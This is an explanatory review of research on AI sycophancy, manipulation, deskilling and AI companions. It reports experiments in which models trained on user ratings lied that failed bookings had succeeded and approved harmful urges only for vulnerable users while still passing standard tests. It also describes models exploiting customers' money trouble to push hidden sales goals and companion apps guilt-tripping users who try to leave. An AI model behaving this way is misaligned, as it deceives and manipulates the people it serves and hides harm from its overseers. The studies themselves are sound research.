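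Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes sycophancy worse. In one example, a user states a false belief and the model initially agrees with it 20 per cent of the time. If agreeing answers all score one point higher than correcting ones, one unit of training pressure in their formula multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, which raises the rate of agreement to about 40 per cent. If correcting answers score one point higher, the rate falls to about 8 per cent. Firm knowledge gives some protection, because a model that initially agreed only 1 per cent of the time would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time after training that favoured agreement by the same amount.

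They had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many such questions. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they then generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Human feedback therefore does not always make models more sycophantic. These reward models favoured the truthful answers on most of the questions, though a company's private reward model could favour either kind.

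Raters may favour agreement because it feels kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. They did not test this, but it is plausible, and users do rate answers to their own questions when they press the thumbs-up button on a commercial chatbot.

A better training signal helps reduce manipulation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on an imperfect signal learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, evaluators approved far fewer wrong answers. The models are now old, but this is one of the few experiments of its kind with human evaluators.

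Sycophancy also affects personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to reward. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models, which have since been surpassed, endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did, even when the users described deception or something illegal. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. Yet according to the paper's 2025 preprint, they rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. Real users also gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations that *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) flagged as potentially disempowering.

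A company that wants customers to return gains from flattering them, at least for a while. Companies whose companion apps try to keep users from leaving have an even stronger motive to flatter.

### Training on the thumbs-up button

User ratings are attractive as training material because they cost the company nothing and arrive continuously. When a user rates an answer, the model may also have a great deal of information about the person judging it, whereas it has none about a paid stranger.

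For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of going. In another, users said they felt tempted to take drugs, steal or become violent. Some wanted approval and rewarded the model for giving it, so the model learned to approve of these urges, even though it had already been through ordinary safety training.

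The researchers then made the second setting more realistic by having only 2 per cent of users reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in what they wrote. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training, presumably because the tests did not resemble conversations with the vulnerable users.

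Attempts to fix the problem were disappointing. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but helped little in the drug and theft conversations, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to spot.

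Other language models, not real people, played the users, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore does not show how common such users are, and the Llama and Gemma models in it were far weaker than today's. Its most useful finding is that a model can learn bad behaviour even when only a minority of users reward it, because a model that can tell users apart can treat each group in the way that group rewards.

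OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The ratings helped produce a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

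Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease. It finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

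This is the best evidence that the mechanism can operate outside a laboratory, but OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's memory, and said only in an early assessment that the ratings had "likely" amplified the problem. It also did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people, as happened in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, or that anyone's preferences had changed in those few days.

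### Competition, and plain instructions

Besides ratings, competition for an audience can push a model to mislead people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In each round the audience chose between two messages, and the model learned from the winner. Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, misleading or harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure.

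In the study, the share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose after training from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, an increase of 188.6 per cent. For the other model, it fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. The second model's misleading sales pitches became only slightly more common, rising from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material.

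GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience, but El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. This makes the commercial advantage more believable, but it doesn't show that the false claims won people over, since the training changed the writing in other ways too. The results suggest that competition for attention can make a model somewhat less honest, though the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the task.

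A business can also make a chatbot manipulative through instructions alone. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden sales goal that conflicted with the advice they would otherwise have given. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the goal, but with the goal it used the customer's money trouble as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or lack of money to do so.

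Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the less suitable option rose from 13.9 per cent with no goal to 54.1 per cent with one. A promise of points for success raised it to 69.3 per cent. Exploitation was 10.4 percentage points more common when customers disclosed money trouble than when they said money was no issue, after allowing for how the models behaved without a goal. Customers who said they did not understand the subject were exploited slightly less than well-informed ones. These were written scenarios, so the study measures what the models will say, not how many people would take the voucher.

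Most of the models in the study did not refuse this kind of instruction, but developers can evidently build one that does. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1 per cent of its replies.

### Can companies see the problem and correct it?

The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is good evidence that developers can catch and correct manipulative behaviour. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, reversed the update and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future launches. Other developers also test for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* extends tests that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro, using conversations about public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India.

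But GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice, and it affected everyone. A model that mistreats 2 per cent of its users would barely change the averages a company monitors, especially if those users rate it highly. A slow shift in users' preferences would be even harder to detect, because the figures would improve. The news app would record rising clicks and no complaints. Reading a model's written reasoning might not help much either, because in the experiments by Williams and colleagues it nearly always presented the harmful reply as good for the user.

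Most technical remedies exist only in theory or in simulations. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs while changing the model as little as possible. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a model can endorse a belief by leaving things out. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) said that fully removing sycophancy would take larger changes to how developers build and train models.

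*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting before launch how a system would change its users, then training it with a penalty for unwanted changes. In simulations, penalised systems caused shifts significantly closer to those the researchers had defined as safe. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit both how much a system changes its users and how quickly. A simple limit would work for the news reader. If the app could raise her interest in outrage by no more than 10 points, it would never recover the clicks it lost in the first two weeks, so even a far-sighted system would leave her tastes alone.

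Any such limit needs a baseline, an estimate of how the person would have changed without the system. The baseline is given in an invented example, but nobody knows what it would be for someone who has used a feed or an assistant since childhood.

Even a company that could measure the shift might not want to stop it. After ten weeks of outrage, returning the news reader to her original tastes would cut her click rate from 80 to 50 per cent, and she might resent the change. Commercial pressure discourages influence that eventually annoys people. YouTube had reason to worry about clickbait, for example, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's emphasis on immediate ratings left users dissatisfied over time. Commercial pressure is much less effective against influence that people come to like, because the company's figures then look good and its customers and shareholders favour leaving the system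 as it is.

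## Handing decisions to AI and losing the skill to make them

In Krook's version of the argument, people give up control of their lives to AI because its advice is good, so this can happen even if the AI company does not flatter or mislead them. The needs at stake are autonomy and competence, since a person who stops making decisions may also lose the ability to make them.

### A guardian for the whole species

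Krook makes four assumptions:

1. People are free agents, and no reward can make up for the loss of their autonomy.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until choosing for themselves only gets them worse results and no longer makes sense.
4. Institutions will come to prefer AI's decisions and resist human ones.

Krook compares the outcome to the conservatorship of the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, and whether she could marry or have children. The arrangement lasted from 2008 to 2021, although she was well enough to go on world tours. "I just want my life back," she told the court. He thinks life under a vastly more intelligent AI would feel much the same, even if it gave everyone better finances, careers and relationships.

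The comparison is weaker than it looks. As Krook notes, courts treat conservatorship as a last resort for people they judge incapable. They don't impose it just because a relative would make better decisions. Similarly, an AI's better decisions would not make people incapable unless relying on it eroded their skills, so the comparison depends on evidence of that loss. Spears also had to ask a judge to release her, whereas someone who dislikes an assistant's advice can ignore it, at least until the fourth assumption comes true.

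The first and third assumptions are in tension. If no reward can make up for lost autonomy, then it makes sense to keep deciding for oneself and accept worse results. Krook's best reply is probably that nobody faces that choice all at once. Letting an app choose dinner, a route or an exercise routine gives up almost no autonomy, but a person who hands over ten thousand such choices may find that the app is running their life. On this reading, the first assumption is plausible for the total loss of autonomy but false for each small loss, which people sensibly accept for convenience every day.

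The second assumption has held up well for tasks whose answers someone can check. Krook cites rising scores in medical exams and a finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, and models have kept improving quickly since. It is less clear what it would mean for an AI to be better at choosing someone's job or spouse, because a good choice depends on what that person cares about. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but showed no lasting improvement in well-being. Newer models may give better advice, but the trial supports only half of the third assumption, because people do hand over personal decisions but apparently not because doing so improves their lives.

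Convenience may explain more of people's reliance on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. This habit of relying too heavily on a machine's output predates AI, and psychologists call it automation bias.

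Krook's example for the fourth assumption is self-driving cars. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because the weather is too dangerous. But driving is the easiest case for his argument because bad drivers injure other people, and that reason doesn't apply to stopping an adult from choosing the wrong career.

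The pressure so far is milder. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, describe a large Danish software company that appointed "AI ambassadors" and gave staff a "maturity model" for assessing their own use of AI. This pushes people to use the tools, but it falls far short of resisting decisions made without them.

### What people hand over in real conversations

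The best evidence on how often people surrender their judgement to AI comes from a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, which Sharma and colleagues published in January 2026. They looked for situational disempowerment, in which a person in a given situation holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not their own, or acts against their own values.

In one example, a woman has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could tell her that the forest is degraded scrubland when it actually shelters endangered species. It could pressure her to rank jobs above wildlife when she otherwise would not. Or she could ask it to write her public comment because she is short of time, and the result might not express what she thinks.

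A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. They took conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

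| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user relies on the AI to say what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions in many areas of life to the AI | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

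Roughly one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion showed signs that the user had come to hold a false belief. The last column includes moderate cases, so it does not show that most severe cases did harm.

The model rarely invented things outright. More often, the user suggested something, for example that relatives and officials were spying on them. The model agreed emphatically, and the user built on its agreement. In cases of action distortion, people sent partners and relatives messages that Claude had written, and some regretted it at once because the words did not feel like their own. A few users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

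Distortion was more likely when any of four conditions, which the researchers call amplifying factors, was present. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was the most common, appearing in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200 and severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500. In 1 in 3,900, the user treated the AI as a supreme authority, sometimes calling it "Master". These correlations don't establish cause, because a person in crisis may both rely on an assistant and hold false beliefs for other reasons.

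About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate for software development was below 1 per cent, which lowers the overall average because software made up about 40 per cent of all conversations.

How alarming these rates are depends on how the severe conversations are distributed among users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. If these were spread evenly, someone who talked to the chatbot three times a day would average fewer than one a year. It is more likely that a small number of people have many of them, but the researchers could not check this because they examined each transcript separately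 and could not follow anyone over time.

The automated ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". Severe cases are also rare enough that small errors matter. If the model wrongly rated a hypothetical 1 in 3,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for more than two fifths of the severe reality distortion in the table. Other errors lower the counts, because the first filter lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret following advice often don't return to the chat to say so.

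Users generally rated potentially disempowering conversations above average, but approval fell below average when a conversation showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Approval stayed above average when the user had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. This supports premise 4, that people may not notice what they have lost, more strongly for beliefs than for actions.

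Anthropic's training did not seem to be the main cause. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used one of the company's reward models to select the highest-scoring one. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so ordinary training of this kind may do little to worsen or reduce the problem.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the rise, but the increase continued for months, and the researchers could not explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, so that personal conversations made up more of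 the sample.

All this evidence comes from one company's product and from models that have since been surpassed. It also lacks a comparison with human advice. A friend who declares that somebody's boyfriend is a narcissist would fail the same test, and nobody has counted how often friends do that. The study does show that users usually ask for these answers. In its summary, Anthropic attributes disempowerment to "people voluntarily ceding" their agency. That fits Krook's account of people willingly handing over decisions, except that in the worst conversations the AI's judgement was bad.

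### Worse without the tool, or worse for good

Someone who does badly after losing access to an AI tool may have stopped trying, never learned the skill, or lost it. Only the last of these is deskilling, and it is the hardest to demonstrate.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions with access to GPT-5, while the others worked alone. The researchers then took the assistant away and gave everyone three more questions. Nobody lost money by skipping a question or getting it wrong.

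| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after AI | Correct, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second row is more reliable than the first. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who could not solve the early problems, but anyone with an assistant could pass that test by copying, so weaker participants probably remained in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Using a newer model than GPT-5 would have changed little, because the researchers had already given the assistant the solutions.

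Adults don't forget how fractions work in fifteen minutes, so the participants who used AI either had less practice than the control group or made less effort once the help was gone. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel harder by comparison. Everyone took the test immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the effect fades within hours or accumulates when people use AI every day.

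How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who mostly asked for answers later got 65 per cent right on their own, while those who asked for hints got 76 per cent, about the same as the control group, which had no AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who ignored it got 89 per cent right, 12 points more than the control group, which suggests that they were more able or more determined to begin with.

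There is better evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students did better during practice, but worse on their own than students who had practised without it. A version that worked more like a tutor avoided most of the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). In a small trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some programmers AI help with an unfamiliar software library, and those programmers understood it less well afterwards than the others did. According to *Brainrot* (2026), they were also worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively, and saved no significant time. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had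 used ChatGPT for coursework showed lasting deficits. Of these trials, Barcaui's comes closest to showing a durable effect, but it concerns knowledge that the students were still acquiring.

The best-known evidence for the loss of an established skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out polyps. They compared 795 examinations done without AI before the change with 648 done without AI after it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

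*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections to this comparison, which was not randomised. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although one would expect them to if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial found that this class of AI did not improve detection, which makes it harder to see how doctors came to depend on it. The drop is worrying enough to justify a proper trial, but it is weak support for a claim about the whole human species. The study also involved image recognition, not a language model.

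Other studies found weaker evidence of skill loss. A 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance while they had it but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. However, weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. More usefully, the study found that people's scores with AI overstated how well they would do without it, so a manager who sees only the assisted work could miss a loss of skill for years.

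### What users notice about themselves

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter (74) said they were dependent on them. Some said they could not make a decision until they had talked to a chatbot, and one programmer felt their coding skills weaken as they spent more time reviewing code and less writing it. Using self-determination theory, Milton and colleagues interpret these accounts as showing that handing over decisions weakens autonomy and that the feeling of fading ability damages competence.

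The people who called themselves dependent were also more likely to say they used AI to improve their abilities. On average, they disagreed with the statements in standard questionnaires on AI dependence, many of which are about distress and emotional need. Their problem was more practical, in that they had stopped doing certain things for themselves.

Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, had the same difficulty with questionnaires. They followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada through a semester-long team project, and only the students' own words showed how far some had surrendered their judgement. Those students let AI design and write their systems until they could not understand the code, and then they needed AI even more because nobody on the team could repair the code without it. They felt ashamed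 and lost interest in the work. Cassee and colleagues also use self-determination theory. They suspect that deadlines outside the students' control undermined their autonomy, and that working with an AI that seemed to know more than they did undermined their competence.

But other students in the same course kept their judgement or recovered it. They made the AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code and asked it to explain what it had produced. One student compared AI to milk in tea, which improves the drink until there is so much that you have to start again. Looser deadlines and some teaching on how to work with AI seem to have helped these students.

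These are small studies of people's own impressions, and people who feel less capable may not be less capable. But the studies count against the strongest form of premise 4, because the participants noticed the loss and many disliked it. The students' recovery is also slight evidence against premise 6, that the damage is irreversible, though they had relied on AI for months rather than a lifetime.

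Experienced workers more often complain about a loss of meaning. In their 21 interviews at the Danish company, Alami and colleagues found software professionals who accepted AI but felt that it had taken away the craft they were proud of, and some kept up routines to preserve their skills. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks. The tasks that AI could plausibly perform or speed up were more often ones that workers associated with creativity, freedom and happiness, while tasks built on personal relationships were less exposed. The survey measured what AI could do, not what workers had lost, but if companies automate the exposed tasks, work may provide less autonomy and less sense of competence before it becomes lonelier.

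### Which skills people can afford to lose

People have handed long division to calculators and map reading to satellite navigation, and few feel diminished. Sharma and colleagues give the similar example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They hold that losing a skill disempowers a person only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. Krook is more pessimistic and fears that people will lose critical thinking, decision-making and the ability to care for one another, and that "humans will become more like machines".

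Sharma and colleagues are surely right about the stars, but their test would also protect most of the skills on Krook's list, so the disagreement is narrower than it seems. It is mainly about the benevolent guardian. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person rather than by what the person can do. By their definition, a man whose AI told him only the truth and always acted on his values would not be disempowered, even if he could no longer make any decision himself. For Krook, he would have lost everything that matters. Doyal and Gough's theory of need supports Krook here, because it treats autonomy as a capacity.

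Such a guardian may also be impossible in practice. People find out what they value partly by making choices and living with the results, and Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover their values for themselves. An AI that served someone who had stopped choosing would have to work from that person's old values or supply new ones.

The calculator objection is strong for any single skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points to a large body of research on earlier technologies that counts against the fear of deskilling. The objection is weaker for skills that other skills depend on. Liu and colleagues observe that a child who never masters fractions cannot go on to algebra, whatever device they use. The students who kept their judgement in Cassee and colleagues' study could do so because they knew enough about software to see when the AI was wrong. A general assistant can also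 take over the decision about what to calculate, which a calculator leaves to its user. Checking an AI's advice on a subject usually takes some knowledge of that subject, so it is hard to say in advance which skills are safe to lose.

AI doesn't always weaken skills. The mathematics tutor avoided most of the harm that the ordinary chatbot did, and one of Milton and colleagues' participants said that a chatbot's feedback had made them better at talking to people. So far, though, the trials described here provide clearer evidence that a well-designed assistant can avoid damaging skills than that it can improve them. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) also concludes, partly from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, that pairing people with AI doesn't reliably combine the strengths of both.

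Getting people to use the version that requires effort from them may be the harder problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists possible remedies, such as periodically testing whether employees rely too much on AI, but warns that people often delegate because it is convenient. Schools and employers can require some practice without AI, but adults who consult an assistant about their own lives would have to choose the extra effort themselves. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that many prefer to be told what to do. The safety report calls the idea that such individual losses could together weaken whole institutions "highly speculative", and says that researchers still lack methods to detect this.

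## AI companions and the need for other people

Friendship takes effort, and a chatbot can spare people that effort. But people need relatedness, meaning close ties with other people. If AI companions only seem to meet this need, that would support premise 3, that people who rely on AI go without things they need.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, found that people confide in chatbots because they are always available, do not judge and spare other people the burden of listening. AI companions can also remember what a user told them last month, and they tend to agree with the user. The user doesn't have to do anything for them in return, which is perhaps the biggest difference from a friend, who may need help too.

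An AI companion might meet the need for relatedness by itself, supplement a person's human ties or substitute for them. Users might say that it helps in any of these cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to measure how lonely users feel and how much they see other people, preferably over months. If a companion can meet the need by itself, people with few human ties should do about as well with one as people with many. If it supplements human ties, loneliness should fall while friendships hold steady or grow. If it substitutes for them, users should feel better after each chat but gradually see less of other people. Researchers also need a comparison group without the companion, because lonely people may simply use companions more.

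### How many people use them

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, selected to match the census. During the previous year, a third had turned to AI for company, socialising or emotional support, including 8 per cent who did so every week and 4 per cent who did so every day. These users mostly used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and few used apps designed for companionship.

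Figures for American teenagers' use of AI depend heavily on the question asked. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which roughly three quarters had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that only 12 per cent of teenagers, and over 20 per cent of young adults, turn to chatbots for personal support. Many teenagers may be using companions mainly for entertainment.

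### Relief today and loneliness next month

AI companions do seem to relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people rated their loneliness before and after a conversation. Talking to a companion helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Loneliness also fell over a week of use, and the main reason seemed to be that the chatbot made people feel heard. Newer chatbots are probably better at this than the ones in the study.

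A Canadian trial found no such benefit over two weeks. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students either texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Texting a fellow student may have helped because that student can become a friend.

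*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger, four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Over the month, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

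The assigned conditions made little difference. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those who used either voice were a little less lonely than those who typed. These comparisons don't isolate the effects of the conditions, because the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, which the voices themselves increased.

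People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers allowed for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and one averaged nearly 28. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more, so this pattern does not show that heavy use causes loneliness.

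Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing what makes a companion harmful, because they randomised how warm it was. They made five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model far weaker than today's, by altering its internal workings. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, confided in the user and claimed to have had experiences of its own. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the study talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

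At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, users of the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and became keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

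About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign of developing dependence. Roughly one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. This is good evidence that a developer can create attachment that brings no benefit. It is weaker evidence of harm, since people who had a month of warm conversations were about as well as those who had cold ones.

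### Do users see less of other people?

Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or use no chatbot. People given the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people. Their lower satisfaction probably came from comparing their friends with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

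*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on how AI use affects human contact. The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and in-person contact rose by 0.18 more, though both effects are small. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely and also felt more competent and autonomous, but general well-being had not changed.

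Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84 per cent of these people, and some said that without the assistant they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. An assistant can therefore displace human contact even when people do not use it for company. But the participants knew which group they were in, and may have expected a break from AI to do them good. More of the one-day group also dropped out, 26 per cent compared with 14 per cent.

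Year-long studies have so far relied on correlations. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then, about a quarter had stopped using the app. At the second survey, those most involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with people, but they measured involvement, contact and well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people with little company may instead have turned to the app. Involvement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later.

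Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, were better placed to see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. They surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, and more chatbot use predicted greater loneliness. But the second result rests on a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use predicted no decline on a broader measure of social connection, and the researchers urge caution about the whole analysis.

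The randomised and year-long studies suggest that AI replaces some human company, but that the average effect is small. The average could be small even if a minority of people withdraw almost completely.

### Making it hard to say goodbye

Most companion apps earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined whether apps put emotional pressure on users who say goodbye. In 200 conversations with each of six apps, a language model posing as a user chatted briefly and then said it was leaving.

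Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation, in an average of 37.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so a companion app evidently doesn't have to manipulate its users. These rates are from 2025, and the apps may have changed since.

The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4, now an old model, and say goodbye. They varied the companion's reply to the goodbye and measured how long people stayed.

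| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
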